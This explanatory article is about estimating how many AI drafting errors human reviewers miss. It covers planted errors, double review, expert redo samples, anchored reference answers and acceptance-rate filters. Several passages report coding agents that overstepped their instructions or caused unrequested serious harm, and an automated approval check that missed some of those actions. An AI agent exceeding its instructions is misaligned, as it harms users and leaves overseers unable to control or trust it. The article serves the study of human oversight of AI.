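Reviewers who see fewer real errors might start to correct trivial things. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items into categories without being told whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include items in it that they would previously have left out. If reviewers did the same, the edit rate would stay up, but more of the logged edits would reflect preferences and fewer would fix errors.

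### What rarity does to a log

Suppose that reviewers of AI drafts behave like the people in Wolfe's experiment and also needlessly edit 5% of correct drafts. For every 1,000 drafts, the log would contain:

| Wrong drafts | Catch rate | Edits that fix an error | Needless edits | Drafts sent with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 93% | 465 | 25 | 35 |
| 100 | 84% | 84 | 45 | 16 |
| 10 | 70% | 7 | 50 | 3 |

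A better model still makes the final output safer. When the number of wrong drafts falls from 100 to 10, the number sent with an error falls from 16 to three. Errors sent fall only about fivefold because reviewers now catch a smaller share. But in Lijo's model, where reviewers weigh the effort of checking, the share of drafts sent with an error can stay constant as the AI improves.

The edit log is a poorer record of errors when the model is better. Two thirds of the edits to the weaker model's drafts fix an error, compared with one in eight of the edits to the better model's drafts. The total number of edits falls by just over half, while errors fall by 90%. Comparing raw edit rates would therefore underestimate the improvement, and training a new model on the better model's edits would mostly teach it the reviewers' preferences.

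The affine correction deals with this only if the evaluator knows the needless-edit rate, n, very precisely. With the rates measured on the weaker model (c = 0.84 and n = 0.05), it estimates that 0.8% of the better model's drafts are wrong, close to the true 1%. But the estimate drops to 0.2% if the needless-edit rate has fallen from 5% to 4.5%, and rises to 1.4% if the rate has risen to 5.5%. Such a drift is quite possible. In the study by Evans and colleagues, false alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, although that difference could be due to chance.

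Random variation also adds a margin of error, about ±1.8 percentage points with 1,000 drafts, so an evaluator couldn't tell from the log whether a model makes no errors or gets 2% of drafts wrong. Narrowing the margin to ±0.3 points would take about 36,000 drafts, and the evaluator would have to assume that c and n stayed constant throughout.

Frequent and recognisable errors are much easier to measure. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a finding that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a catch rate of about 88%. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, so a reviewer can spot it without knowing the patient, and reviewers who find errors in most notes are likely to keep looking for them.

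### Attention over a session

Anthropic's testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% late in one. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had gone through 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved everything quickly. Fatigue or habit may well have contributed, but the drop could overstate their effect.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found no such decline among 360 experts who screened 1,069,566 women in England. The share of cancers they detected didn't measurably change over the course of 200 women's mammograms read without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most experts over two hours.

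The share of women they recalled for further tests did fall, from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th woman, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. In part of the data, two experts had read the same cases in opposite orders, and both became faster and recalled fewer women as they went on, so the order of the cases doesn't explain the trend. In the review formula, c stayed the same while n fell. The experts had not stopped paying attention, though a manager who saw reviewers making 30% fewer corrections in less time would probably conclude that they had.

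Other studies of real practice are less reassuring. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which cancer detections fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies between their first interpretation and the final one rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. The same review describes a study by Hanna and colleagues of nearly three million examinations, which also found more major discrepancies later in shifts. An exhausting day therefore seems to affect accuracy more than a couple of hours of steady reading.

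The English experts also chose their own pace and breaks, and their only task was to find cancers. A permission prompt interrupts a programmer who is trying to do something else, so the quality of that review probably deteriorates faster.

### Reviewers with something at stake

Participants in the tester study may have checked less carefully than people who would suffer from a mistake. A paid tester loses nothing if a command wipes a test environment, but a programmer could lose a week's work.

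Motivation affects how many rare targets people find. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) asked people with no medical training to look for cancers that appeared in 4% of mammograms. Those who first read a passage stressing that accurate screening saves lives missed fewer cancers than those who read a neutral one, with no detectable increase in false alarms. Having participants sign a pledge to do their best made no difference. Kunar and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which financial rewards reduced misses. Each group in their own study had only 20 people, and the participants' mistakes harmed no one, so the study doesn't establish how much real stakes would improve detection.

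Clinicians in live pilots also behave differently from Anthropic's testers. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that these clinicians used few of the AI's drafts and nearly always needed to edit the ones they used, so they don't appear to have approved drafts by reflex. But the physicians in Biro's study often edited a draft without fixing its error, so frequent editing doesn't establish a high catch rate.

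Anthropic accepts that careful people may do better than its testers did. It wrote in its earlier article that automated approval is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. At the time, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

Many people choose not to check AI output even when its errors would affect them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can delete files or change a system. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. These users are working on their own code and have presumably decided that avoiding the interruptions is worth the risk.

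Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. This is fairly weak evidence that having something at stake doesn't make users' manual approval safer. The two groups may have had different users and tasks, a language model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions. It also doesn't show how many harmful commands users refused.

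Professionals with serious responsibilities also miss a lot. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover test in which airport screeners failed to detect over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. Radiologists in a study by Evans and colleagues missed more cancers when they believed the patients were real than when they knew they were in an experiment. Having something at stake may well raise the catch rate above 13.6%, but in the radiology study any extra motivation did not make up for the rarity of cancer.

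## Measuring your own reviewers' catch rate

Catch rates vary so much between experiments that an organisation can't use one from someone else's study. To measure its own, it can plant known errors, have two people review the same draft, ask experts to redo a sample from scratch, or wait to see which mistakes turn up later.

### Planted errors and clean drafts

The most direct method is to put known errors into some drafts and measure the share that reviewers fix, which is the catch rate, c. The needless-edit rate, n, is the share of correct drafts that reviewers change, so measuring it also requires drafts that experts have verified as correct. The evaluator controls what people see, as search engines do when they randomly swap results to measure attention.

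Reviewers shouldn't be able to tell the test drafts from ordinary ones. The evaluator also has to choose the clean drafts without looking at what reviewers did to them. Picking them from the accepted drafts, for example, would guarantee that n is zero.

Suppose reviewers edit 120 of 1,000 ordinary drafts, catch 40 of 100 planted errors, and edit 5 of 100 clean drafts. Then c is 0.40 and n is 0.05, the same as for model A, and the affine correction again gives an error rate, e, of (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.20.

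Epidemiologists know this correction as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. They use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, write it as

prevalence = (share testing positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive, corresponds to c, and specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, corresponds to 1 − n. Substituting c and 1 − n for them gives the formula for drafts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator for AI models that grade other models' answers, so users of the estimator can use a large body of existing statistics.

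For each draft with a planted error, evaluators should record whether the reviewer fixed the error and whether the reviewer changed anything at all, since Biro's physicians often edited a draft without fixing its error. The formula uses the share of these drafts that reviewers edited for any reason, while the share in which they fixed the error shows how many errors get through. The example assumes that reviewers who missed the error left the draft unchanged, so the two shares are equal.

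### How many test drafts are enough

The estimate of 20% is much less certain than it looks. If there are N ordinary drafts, m planted errors and k clean drafts, and P is the edit rate, Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance is

[P(1 − P)/N + c(1 − c)e²/m + n(1 − n)(1 − e)²/k] / (c − n)².

The three terms in the square brackets reflect chance variation in the ordinary drafts, the planted errors and the clean drafts. In the example they make up 21%, 19% and 60% of the total. The standard error is 6.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 33%.

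Clean drafts matter most because most ordinary drafts are correct, so a small mistake in n affects many of them. If reviewers had edited seven clean drafts instead of five, the estimate would have dropped from 20% to 15%. If they had caught 45 planted errors instead of 40, it would have dropped only to 17.5%.

| Ordinary drafts | Planted errors | Clean drafts | Margin around the 20% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
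| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | ±12.6 points |
| 100,000 | 100 | 100 | ±11.2 points |
| 1,000 | 400 | 100 | ±11.7 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 400 | ±9.3 points |
| 1,000 | 400 | 400 | ±8.0 points |
| 10,000 | 400 | 400 | ±5.9 points |

A huge log adds very little precision if the company has tested its reviewers on only 200 drafts. Adding test drafts would help more, and most of them should be clean. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide a fixed number of test cases between planted and clean drafts to shorten the interval. With 200 test drafts in the example, the best division is about 72 planted and 128 clean, but this narrows the margin only from 12.6 points to 12.2.

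Accurate models are harder to measure. If 2% of drafts were wrong and c and n stayed the same, the original design would have a margin of about 13 points. Nearly 90% of the variance would come from the clean drafts. Even with 1,000 planted errors, narrowing the margin to one point would take about 32,000 clean drafts and 32,000 ordinary ones.

Edwards and colleagues' own example has the same weakness. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had checked the test on 221 people with HIV but only 32 without it, one of whom tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors gives an estimated prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a prevalence anywhere from zero to almost 10%. About 80% of the variance comes from having checked the test on only 32 people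 without HIV.

The simple interval is only approximate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that it is known to perform poorly because it assumes the estimate follows a bell curve. A common alternative is the bootstrap, in which a computer redraws the data at random thousands of times and records how much the estimate varies.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of points from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. The researchers checked the model on 164 pairs and applied the resulting correction to 65,704. They ran a bootstrap of 10,000 rounds, redrawing whole papers instead of single pairs because pairs from the same paper tend to resemble each other. A hospital should redraw whole reviewers for the same reason, since 100 planted errors seen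 by five clinicians give a less reliable estimate of the staff's catch rate than 100 seen by fifty.

Estimates for individual reviewers rest on much smaller samples. If 20 reviewers each see five planted errors, someone with a true catch rate of 40% has an 8% chance of catching none of them, so it would be unfair to discipline anyone on that evidence.

### Why plant errors at all?

Finding clean drafts to plant errors in takes expert work. If 20% of drafts are wrong, experts have to check about 125 random drafts to find 100 clean ones. That check also gives an estimate of the error rate, 25 out of 125, with a margin of error of seven percentage points. This estimate is more precise than the one from the planted-error exercise, and it doesn't depend on the reviewers.

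Someone who wants only the model's current error rate should therefore probably have experts check a random sample instead of planting errors. Planted errors are more useful for measuring the reviewers. Those 125 drafts contain only 25 errors, so a measured catch rate of 40% would have a margin of error of plus or minus 19 points. If the model were wrong 1% of the time, the 125 drafts would contain about one error. An evaluator can plant as many errors as needed, including dangerous ones that a random sample would hardly ever contain, such as a missed blood clot.

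### Planted threats at airports

Airport security has the same problem in an extreme form, because screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. Many countries therefore require *threat image projection*, in which software adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these planted items must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

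Screeners find most of the planted items. Earlier studies reported hit rates of about 80% to 90%, and the rate at the European airport in this study was 88%. But when 51 of the airport's screeners rated 600 of the images, they considered about a third unrealistic. Some planted items seemed to pass through other objects in the bag. Others were in places no terrorist would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners found fault with 65% of the images where the software added the threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those where the threat was inside luggage.

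Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. They still consider it suitable for comparing screeners, because those who find more planted items also do better on a separate certification test.

Undercover tests at US airports in 2015 had much worse results. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reports that staff failed 67 of 70 tests in which government investigators posing as passengers carried mock explosives or banned weapons. The two kinds of test aren't directly comparable, because the investigators were trying to get past the entire checkpoint, including the body search. One of them set off a metal detector, and staff still missed the fake explosive taped to his back, according to Fortune (2015). But a high hit rate on projected images can't replace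 a test of the whole process, just as a clinician who spots planted typos may still miss a wrong diagnosis.

Who runs the test also matters. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony to the US Senate from the federal auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes covert tests of airport screeners that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had used local staff to organise. When the TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse. The TSA already suspected that some of the local tests hadn't stayed secret. A hospital department that tests its own clinicians could easily have the same problem, since the person planting the errors may be a colleague of the people being tested.

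Grover also describes gaps in the data from projected images. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports reported no results. The agency attributed this to new X-ray machines that had incompatible software and had run for long periods with the tests switched off. An organisation that relies on planted errors should therefore check regularly that these errors still reach reviewers.

According to GAO's *Aviation Security* report, the TSA later analysed several months of results and found that the projected images were good for keeping screeners vigilant but of little use for designing their training. The software picks threats at random, so the results may show that a screener needs practice but not what to teach.

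### How planted errors can mislead

If planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, the model looks better than it is. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones. With the same edit rate of 12%, the true share of wrong drafts is 0.07/0.25 = 28%, not 20%. The best planted errors are probably real mistakes that the same model made earlier. Even these are likely to be too easy, because somebody must have noticed them. Before using planted errors, an evaluator could mix them with real ones and ask a few experienced reviewers to tell them apart. If the reviewers do better than chance, the planted errors are not realistic enough.

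The "clean" drafts can contain errors too. If the experts missed an error in 10 of the 100 clean drafts, and reviewers catch these at the usual rate of 40%, reviewers would edit about 8.5 of the 100 drafts instead of 5, and the estimate would fall from 20% to 11%. A second expert check of the clean drafts that reviewers edited would reveal some of these errors, but the evaluator would have to check the unedited drafts just as carefully to avoid a new bias.

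Reviewers may also learn what the planted errors look like. Airport screeners find out immediately when they have spotted a planted image, which keeps them motivated but also gives them practice at recognising the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners could look for flaws in the projection instead of weapons. Someone testing the reviewers of AI drafts could vary the type and position of the errors and replace them often.

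Planting errors can raise the catch rate it is supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare letter among similar ones, and added trials that contained the letter and were followed by feedback. In one experiment, the students' hit rate on the ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. They seem to have improved because the letter appeared more common, not because of the feedback alone.

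The benefit was limited to the kind of target the researchers planted. In another experiment, students searched for both T and O. When only one of these letters appeared in the extra trials, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Reading a draft is a different task, but planted dosing errors might similarly make clinicians watch doses more closely without helping them notice missing questions. An evaluator who applied the catch rate for doses to all errors would then overestimate how many errors clinicians catch.

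The effect could be large for an accurate model. If 1% of 1,000 drafts are wrong, adding 100 drafts with planted errors and 100 clean ones raises the share of wrong drafts to 9%. The resulting catch rate would describe unusually alert reviewers, and it would probably fall once the planting stopped. An evaluator could instead plant one error for every 200 ordinary drafts, but would then need 20,000 ordinary drafts to collect 100 results. Continuous planting at a low rate avoids this drop, because the catch rate is then measured under the same conditions as the logged corrections.

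The most serious danger is that a planted error reaches a customer or patient. Anthropic's testers worked in a separate test environment, but tests during live work need a technical barrier. After the reviewer presses send, the software could hold every message with a planted error, reveal the test, and return the original draft for review. If the barrier fails, the message should stay unsent. Reviewers would have to review these messages twice, and the delay may be unacceptable for urgent ones.

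A safer option is to use old messages that someone has already answered, with sending disabled, but reviewers may notice that the messages are old or treat them less seriously. Whichever option an organisation chooses, it should tell staff that it uses planted errors, without saying when, because clinicians who discover a secret test in a patient's messages may reasonably stop trusting the system.

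Finally, the rates go out of date. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that calibration data for an AI judge can be reused across models only if the judge behaves the same way with each one. Human reviewers are unlikely to meet that condition, so a new model requires new test drafts made from its own output. A major change in staff or workload also requires new test drafts.

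Edwards and colleagues note that an impossible result, such as a negative error rate, can mean that the test data don't apply to the main data. But outdated rates can also give a plausible answer, as model A's rates did when used for model B.

### Two reviewers and capture-recapture

An organisation can also estimate missed errors without planting any, by having two people review the same drafts independently. This adapts an old method for counting wild animals. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, then later catch a second group and see how many are already marked. If many are, the population is probably small. Similarly, if the two reviewers find mostly the same errors, they have probably missed few.

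Suppose that one reviewer finds 30 errors, another finds 24, and 12 of these are the same. The first reviewer found half of the second reviewer's errors (12 of 24). If the first reviewer also found half of all the errors, there must be 60 in total. In general,

total errors = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both,

which here is 30 × 24 / 12 = 60. Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different errors, so they missed an estimated 18. The calculation also gives a catch rate for each of them, 50% for the first and 40% for the second.

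This estimate doesn't require anyone to know the right answers in advance, but both reviewers must work from the original draft without seeing each other's edits. Someone then has to match their corrections and discard the needless ones. If each reviewer also made ten needless edits, none of them shared, counting those as errors would raise the estimate from 60 to 40 × 34 / 12 = 113. Chance can also change the estimate substantially when the reviewers catch few of the same errors. If both had caught nine of the same errors instead of 12, the estimate would be 30 × 24 / 9 = 80.

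Shared blind spots cause a bias in the other direction. The formula assumes all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and each reviewer catches 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. On average, each finds 50 errors, and they have 34 in common, mostly obvious ones. The estimate is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. Together the reviewers have found 66 different errors, so they appear to have missed about eight when they actually missed 34.

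Errors that neither reviewer can find don't affect the calculation. If the drafts in the first example also contained 40 errors that nobody could spot without information missing from the file, the answer would still be 60. Two clinicians with the same training who read the same persuasive draft probably miss many of the same errors.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after people inspect a document or program, as *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* recounts. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested how well it works in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. They used eight requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects, which six to eight people had inspected. They combined the inspectors into many different teams of two to six and compared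 the estimate for each team with the true number of defects.

The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method met the researchers' standard, which was a typical error of no more than 20% without extreme outliers. The version they preferred allows for some defects being harder to find than others. With three inspectors, its median estimate was 27% below the true number of defects. With four or five, its median error was small, although single estimates could still be far off.

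Researchers have tried to correct the low estimates with data from past inspections. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) found that a correction based on experience improved the estimates. Briand and colleagues had less success with a similar approach and concluded that it has theoretical limits. The size of the underestimate depends on the mix of easy and hard errors, which can change from one document to the next.

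Few organisations would pay four people to review every reply to a patient. With two reviewers, it seems safest to treat the capture-recapture estimate of missed errors as a minimum. If the estimate is 18, the true number is probably higher. The second reviewer also catches additional errors while providing data for the estimate. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into the workload did not improve detection beyond what two screeners achieved.

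Briand and colleagues also mention a method that takes much less effort: asking inspectors what share of the defects they think they found. In one study the median error of these guesses was zero, so they were right on average, though any one inspector's guess could still be unreliable. The method may also depend on inspectors knowing how much they miss, and most of the physicians in Biro's study considered the AI's drafts safe after missing serious errors in them.

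### Experts who never see the draft

Planted errors and double review both rely on people who have read the AI's draft, so neither can measure how far the draft has influenced their idea of a correct answer. To avoid this, an evaluator can have experts do a random sample of cases from scratch, with the same information the reviewer had. Someone else then compares the expert's answer with both the AI's draft and the reviewer's final text, ideally without knowing which is which.

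In the case of the woman with nausea, an expert who hadn't seen the draft's dietary advice might well start by asking about pregnancy. Comparing the expert's response with the draft would then show that the draft left out an important question, even if the reviewer had sent it unchanged. Such comparisons are probably the best way to find omissions, which other methods tend to miss.

The sample must include drafts that reviewers accepted. If experts redo only the edited cases, they can learn how many edits were needless but not how many errors reviewers missed. With both accepted and edited drafts, the evaluator can count how many drafts were wrong, how many of those the reviewer fixed, and how many correct drafts the reviewer changed. These counts give direct estimates of e, c and n from real errors.

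The main drawback is the expert time required, since writing a reply takes longer than checking one. Experts also disagree. One might tell the patient with norovirus to wait three weeks and another four, and neither would necessarily be wrong. Having two experts redo some of the same cases shows how much disagreement to expect between competent people. Only differences in substance should count as errors, and the evaluator should write down what counts as substantive before seeing the answers.

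To measure anchoring itself, the evaluator should have ordinary reviewers, instead of experts, answer without seeing the draft. If clinicians recommend four weeks when they see a draft that says three, but six weeks when they don't see it, seeing the draft probably moved their answer towards three. If experts gave the answers without the draft, their greater skill could explain part of the difference.

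The correction log can make an estimate from a small expert sample slightly more precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method called PPI++, which starts from the expert result and adjusts it using cheaper measurements. Suppose experts find errors in 25 of 125 sampled drafts, and reviewers edited 16% of the sample but only 12% of all drafts. The sample probably contained more bad drafts than usual, so the method lowers the estimated share of drafts with errors from 20% to about 18%. The log would reduce the margin of error only from 7.0 points to 6.4, because the reviewers in the example miss 60% of errors and their edits add little to what the experts have already found.

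### Complaints, reverts and failed tests

Some mistakes become apparent later, when a patient complains, a programmer reverts a change (restores the earlier version of the code), or an automated test fails. These outcomes take little effort to collect, and they don't depend on whether the original reviewer was paying attention.

Complaints and reverted code reveal only some of the errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers send out 120 wrong drafts and one in 20 leads to a complaint, the organisation will receive about six complaints. It can't tell from those alone whether there were 120 errors or 12. A patient who gets poor dietary advice may never connect it with feeling worse, while a misspelled name might prompt an immediate complaint. Complaints can also be unjustified, and programmers revert working code when plans change, so someone has to check each case before counting it as an error.

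Newer models look better when outcomes arrive late, because their mistakes have had less time to appear. A fair comparison uses the same follow-up period for every draft, such as 30 days, and ignores anything that happens afterwards. The evaluator then has to wait 30 days for a result, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

Capture-recapture doesn't work with complaints as the second reviewer, because an error that the reviewer corrected never reaches the patient to cause a complaint. The overlap is zero however many errors there are. With code, a company that keeps the original drafts can avoid this problem by running the same tests on the draft and on the version the programmer approved. A test that fails on the draft but passes on the approved version indicates an error that the programmer fixed, while one that fails on both indicates an error that the programmer missed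 or left in. These results give a catch rate, but only for errors that the tests can detect.

Complaints and reverts are also a good source of new errors to plant. They show which real mistakes reviewers missed, so planting similar ones makes the test harder and more realistic than planting invented ones.

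## Scoring and comparing models from correction logs

People who keep correction logs often want to compare models, such as a new version with the old one or one supplier's product with another's. The comparison can be wrong even if they know how many errors reviewers miss, because corrected drafts may favour the model that wrote them, the log may contain only part of what a model produced, and reviewers may read one model's drafts more closely than another's.

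### Corrected drafts as reference answers

To score a model automatically, an evaluator needs a reference answer for each case. The text a reviewer approved can serve as that reference, since it is already available and an expert has signed it. However, the reviewer started from a draft, and if anchoring keeps the final text close to that draft, the model gets credit for answers the reviewer might never have given independently.

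Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much showing people a model's suggestions can raise the model's score. They had crowdworkers tag 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination, using 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people tagged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some people worked unaided. Others saw GPT-4's suggested labels in a plain list, in a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. The experiment and its replications, which used another model and conversations from Boston, involved 410 people in total.

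The researchers then scored GPT-4's labels against the labels of people who worked unaided and people who saw the plain list. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones.

| Label | GPT-4's score against unaided labels | GPT-4's score against assisted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
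| Stress, fear and uncertainty | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Discussion of the post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, and only the reference answers had changed. The score tended to rise most for labels where GPT-4 and the unaided people had disagreed most, which is where an evaluator most needs an independent check. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people had seen its suggestions.

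Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. People failed 11.6% of the simple comprehension questions, and the rate didn't differ significantly between those who had suggestions and those who didn't. They also spent longer on each excerpt when they had GPT-4's suggestions (66 to 79 seconds, compared with 54), though part of that time was spent rating the suggestions.

The unaided labels aren't ground truth either. People often disagreed about which labels applied, and they may have noticed some in GPT-4's list that they had overlooked. If so, part of the increase from 0.47 to 0.79 reflects better reference answers, but the experiment can't show how much. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) point out in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* that a model's agreement with a human reference can improve without its agreement with the truth improving.

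People who have seen the same AI suggestion may agree with each other whether or not it is right, so their agreement, which evaluators often take as a sign of reliable labels, doesn't establish that the labels are correct. Five people unanimously chose only 8% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested when they worked unaided, but 38% when the form highlighted those labels in advance.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that experts may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. Cheng and colleagues found that experts agreed with each other more than crowdworkers did, by 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But older studies found anchoring among trained people too. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), Berzak and colleagues studied people who marked the grammatical structure of English sentences by correcting a program's output.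 The corrections stayed too close to that output. This made the program look more accurate than it was and the annotations worse than the ones people produced without the program's help.

Chen and colleagues found a similar effect among physicians in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (2024). Six radiation oncologists answered simulated messages from cancer patients, first on their own and then by editing GPT-4 drafts. Their own replies were typically 34 words long, the drafts 169, and the edited replies 160. The content of their replies also moved towards that of the drafts. An evaluator who used the edited replies as references would conclude that GPT-4's drafts were almost exactly the length physicians wanted, even though the physicians wrote much shorter replies on their own.

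### How anchored references distort a comparison

A simple formula shows what this does when an evaluator scores each model against its own corrected drafts. Suppose reviewers adopt a share *s* of a model's answers automatically, judge the rest independently, and agree with a share *q* of those. The model's measured agreement is then

s + (1 − s)q.

In Schroeder's experiment, unaided people chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested, while people who saw the suggestions chose between 81% and 87%. The formula reproduces those figures if *s* was between about 68% and 78%.

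If reviewers would independently agree with 40% of one hypothetical model's answers and 60% of another's, and *s* is 70% for both, the models score 82% and 88%, so a 20-point gap shrinks to six points. If the weaker model writes more persuasively and reviewers automatically adopt 85% of its answers, it scores 91% and ranks above the stronger model.

Scoring both models against the old model's corrected drafts causes a different problem, because it favors a new model that resembles the old one. In the norovirus case, the clinician changed the draft's three weeks to four. A new model that suggested six weeks would lose marks, even if the same clinician would have accepted six weeks in a fresh draft. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with a score of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the unaided people's labels, so Llama would probably also have gained from references based on GPT-4's suggestions.

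The remedy is to score both models against one set of references written by people who saw neither model's draft, like the expert answers used to measure reviewers. For short labels, this may not take longer, since the unaided people in Schroeder's experiment were the fastest.

Testing both models on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, which helps when the sample is small. Suppose experts answer 400 messages and find that model 1 gets 80 wrong and model 2 gets 100 wrong, including 50 that both get wrong. The difference is five percentage points. If the two models had answered separate sets of 400 messages, the margin of error would be 5.8 points, too wide to show that either was better. With the same messages, it is 4.4 points, because the 50 messages that both models got wrong no longer add noise to the difference.

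### Suggestions that never reach the log

Good references don't help if the log leaves out the cases where a model would have done badly. *When to Show a Suggestion?* shows how easily software can raise an acceptance rate by leaving out such cases. The study used two weeks of data from 535 Microsoft programmers writing Python with GitHub's Copilot. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion, then calculated what would have happened if Copilot had hidden the suggestions with the lowest predicted chance of acceptance.

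A cautious filter would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. A stronger filter would have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. The table gives the results per 1,000 suggestions, based on the observed acceptance rate of 22.5%.

| | Suggestions shown | Suggestions accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 225 | 22.5% |
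| Cautious filter | 747 | 212 | 28% |
| Stronger filter | 471 | 179 | 38% |

The paper gives 45.6% for the stronger filter and warns that this is probably too high. Its formula removes 4.6% of the accepted suggestions, but the filter hides 46 of the 225 accepted suggestions, or about a fifth. The 4.6% is those 46 as a share of all 1,000 suggestions. Subtracting all 46 from the accepted suggestions gives 38%.

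Either way, the acceptance rate rises sharply although the model that writes the code hasn't changed, so an evaluator can't use acceptance rates to compare two coding models if the software filters their suggestions differently. With the filter, programmers would accept fewer suggestions in total but wouldn't have to read 483 that they would have rejected. That may well be worthwhile, though nobody can tell without testing it on users. Copilot later adopted a minimal version of such a filter.

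The researchers also tested having software use predicted acceptance to choose which suggestion to show. They took 164 programming problems with known solutions and cut each solution into fragments, ranging from the first token (a word or part of a word) to the complete function. For the solution "return np.mean(x)", one fragment would be "return". All the fragments were correct, so showing the complete solution would have saved the programmer the most work.

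When the predictor had at least one line of the solution, it often scored very short fragments highest. In over 60 of the 164 problems, the highest score went to a fragment no longer than a fifth of the solution, and in at least 40 it went to the first token alone. A programmer is more likely to accept one correct word than a long passage that might contain a mistake, so choosing by predicted acceptance favours suggestions that do little. GitHub later changed its own measure for a similar reason.

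No programmers took part in this second test, so it doesn't establish that users would be worse off. The predictor had also learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may have been mostly short to begin with.

An evaluator can keep filtering from distorting a comparison by counting accepted suggestions per opportunity, such as each pause in typing, instead of per suggestion shown. The software can also show a small random sample of the suggestions it would otherwise hide, because without one the evaluator can't tell how many useful suggestions the filter removes. If it shows 5% of these suggestions, each acceptance in the sample counts as 20. Search engineers similarly give more weight to clicks on results that few people look at.

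A hospital has the same problem if it calculates an edit rate only from the drafts clinicians chose to use. This excludes the worst drafts, so a model could appear to improve because clinicians got better at recognising drafts to avoid.

### OpenAI's estimates of unaided success

People also choose which tasks to give an AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents succeed at tasks its researchers delegate to them. Another AI system classifies the outcome of each task, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long each would probably take a person. OpenAI published a follow-up with newer figures in November.

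According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

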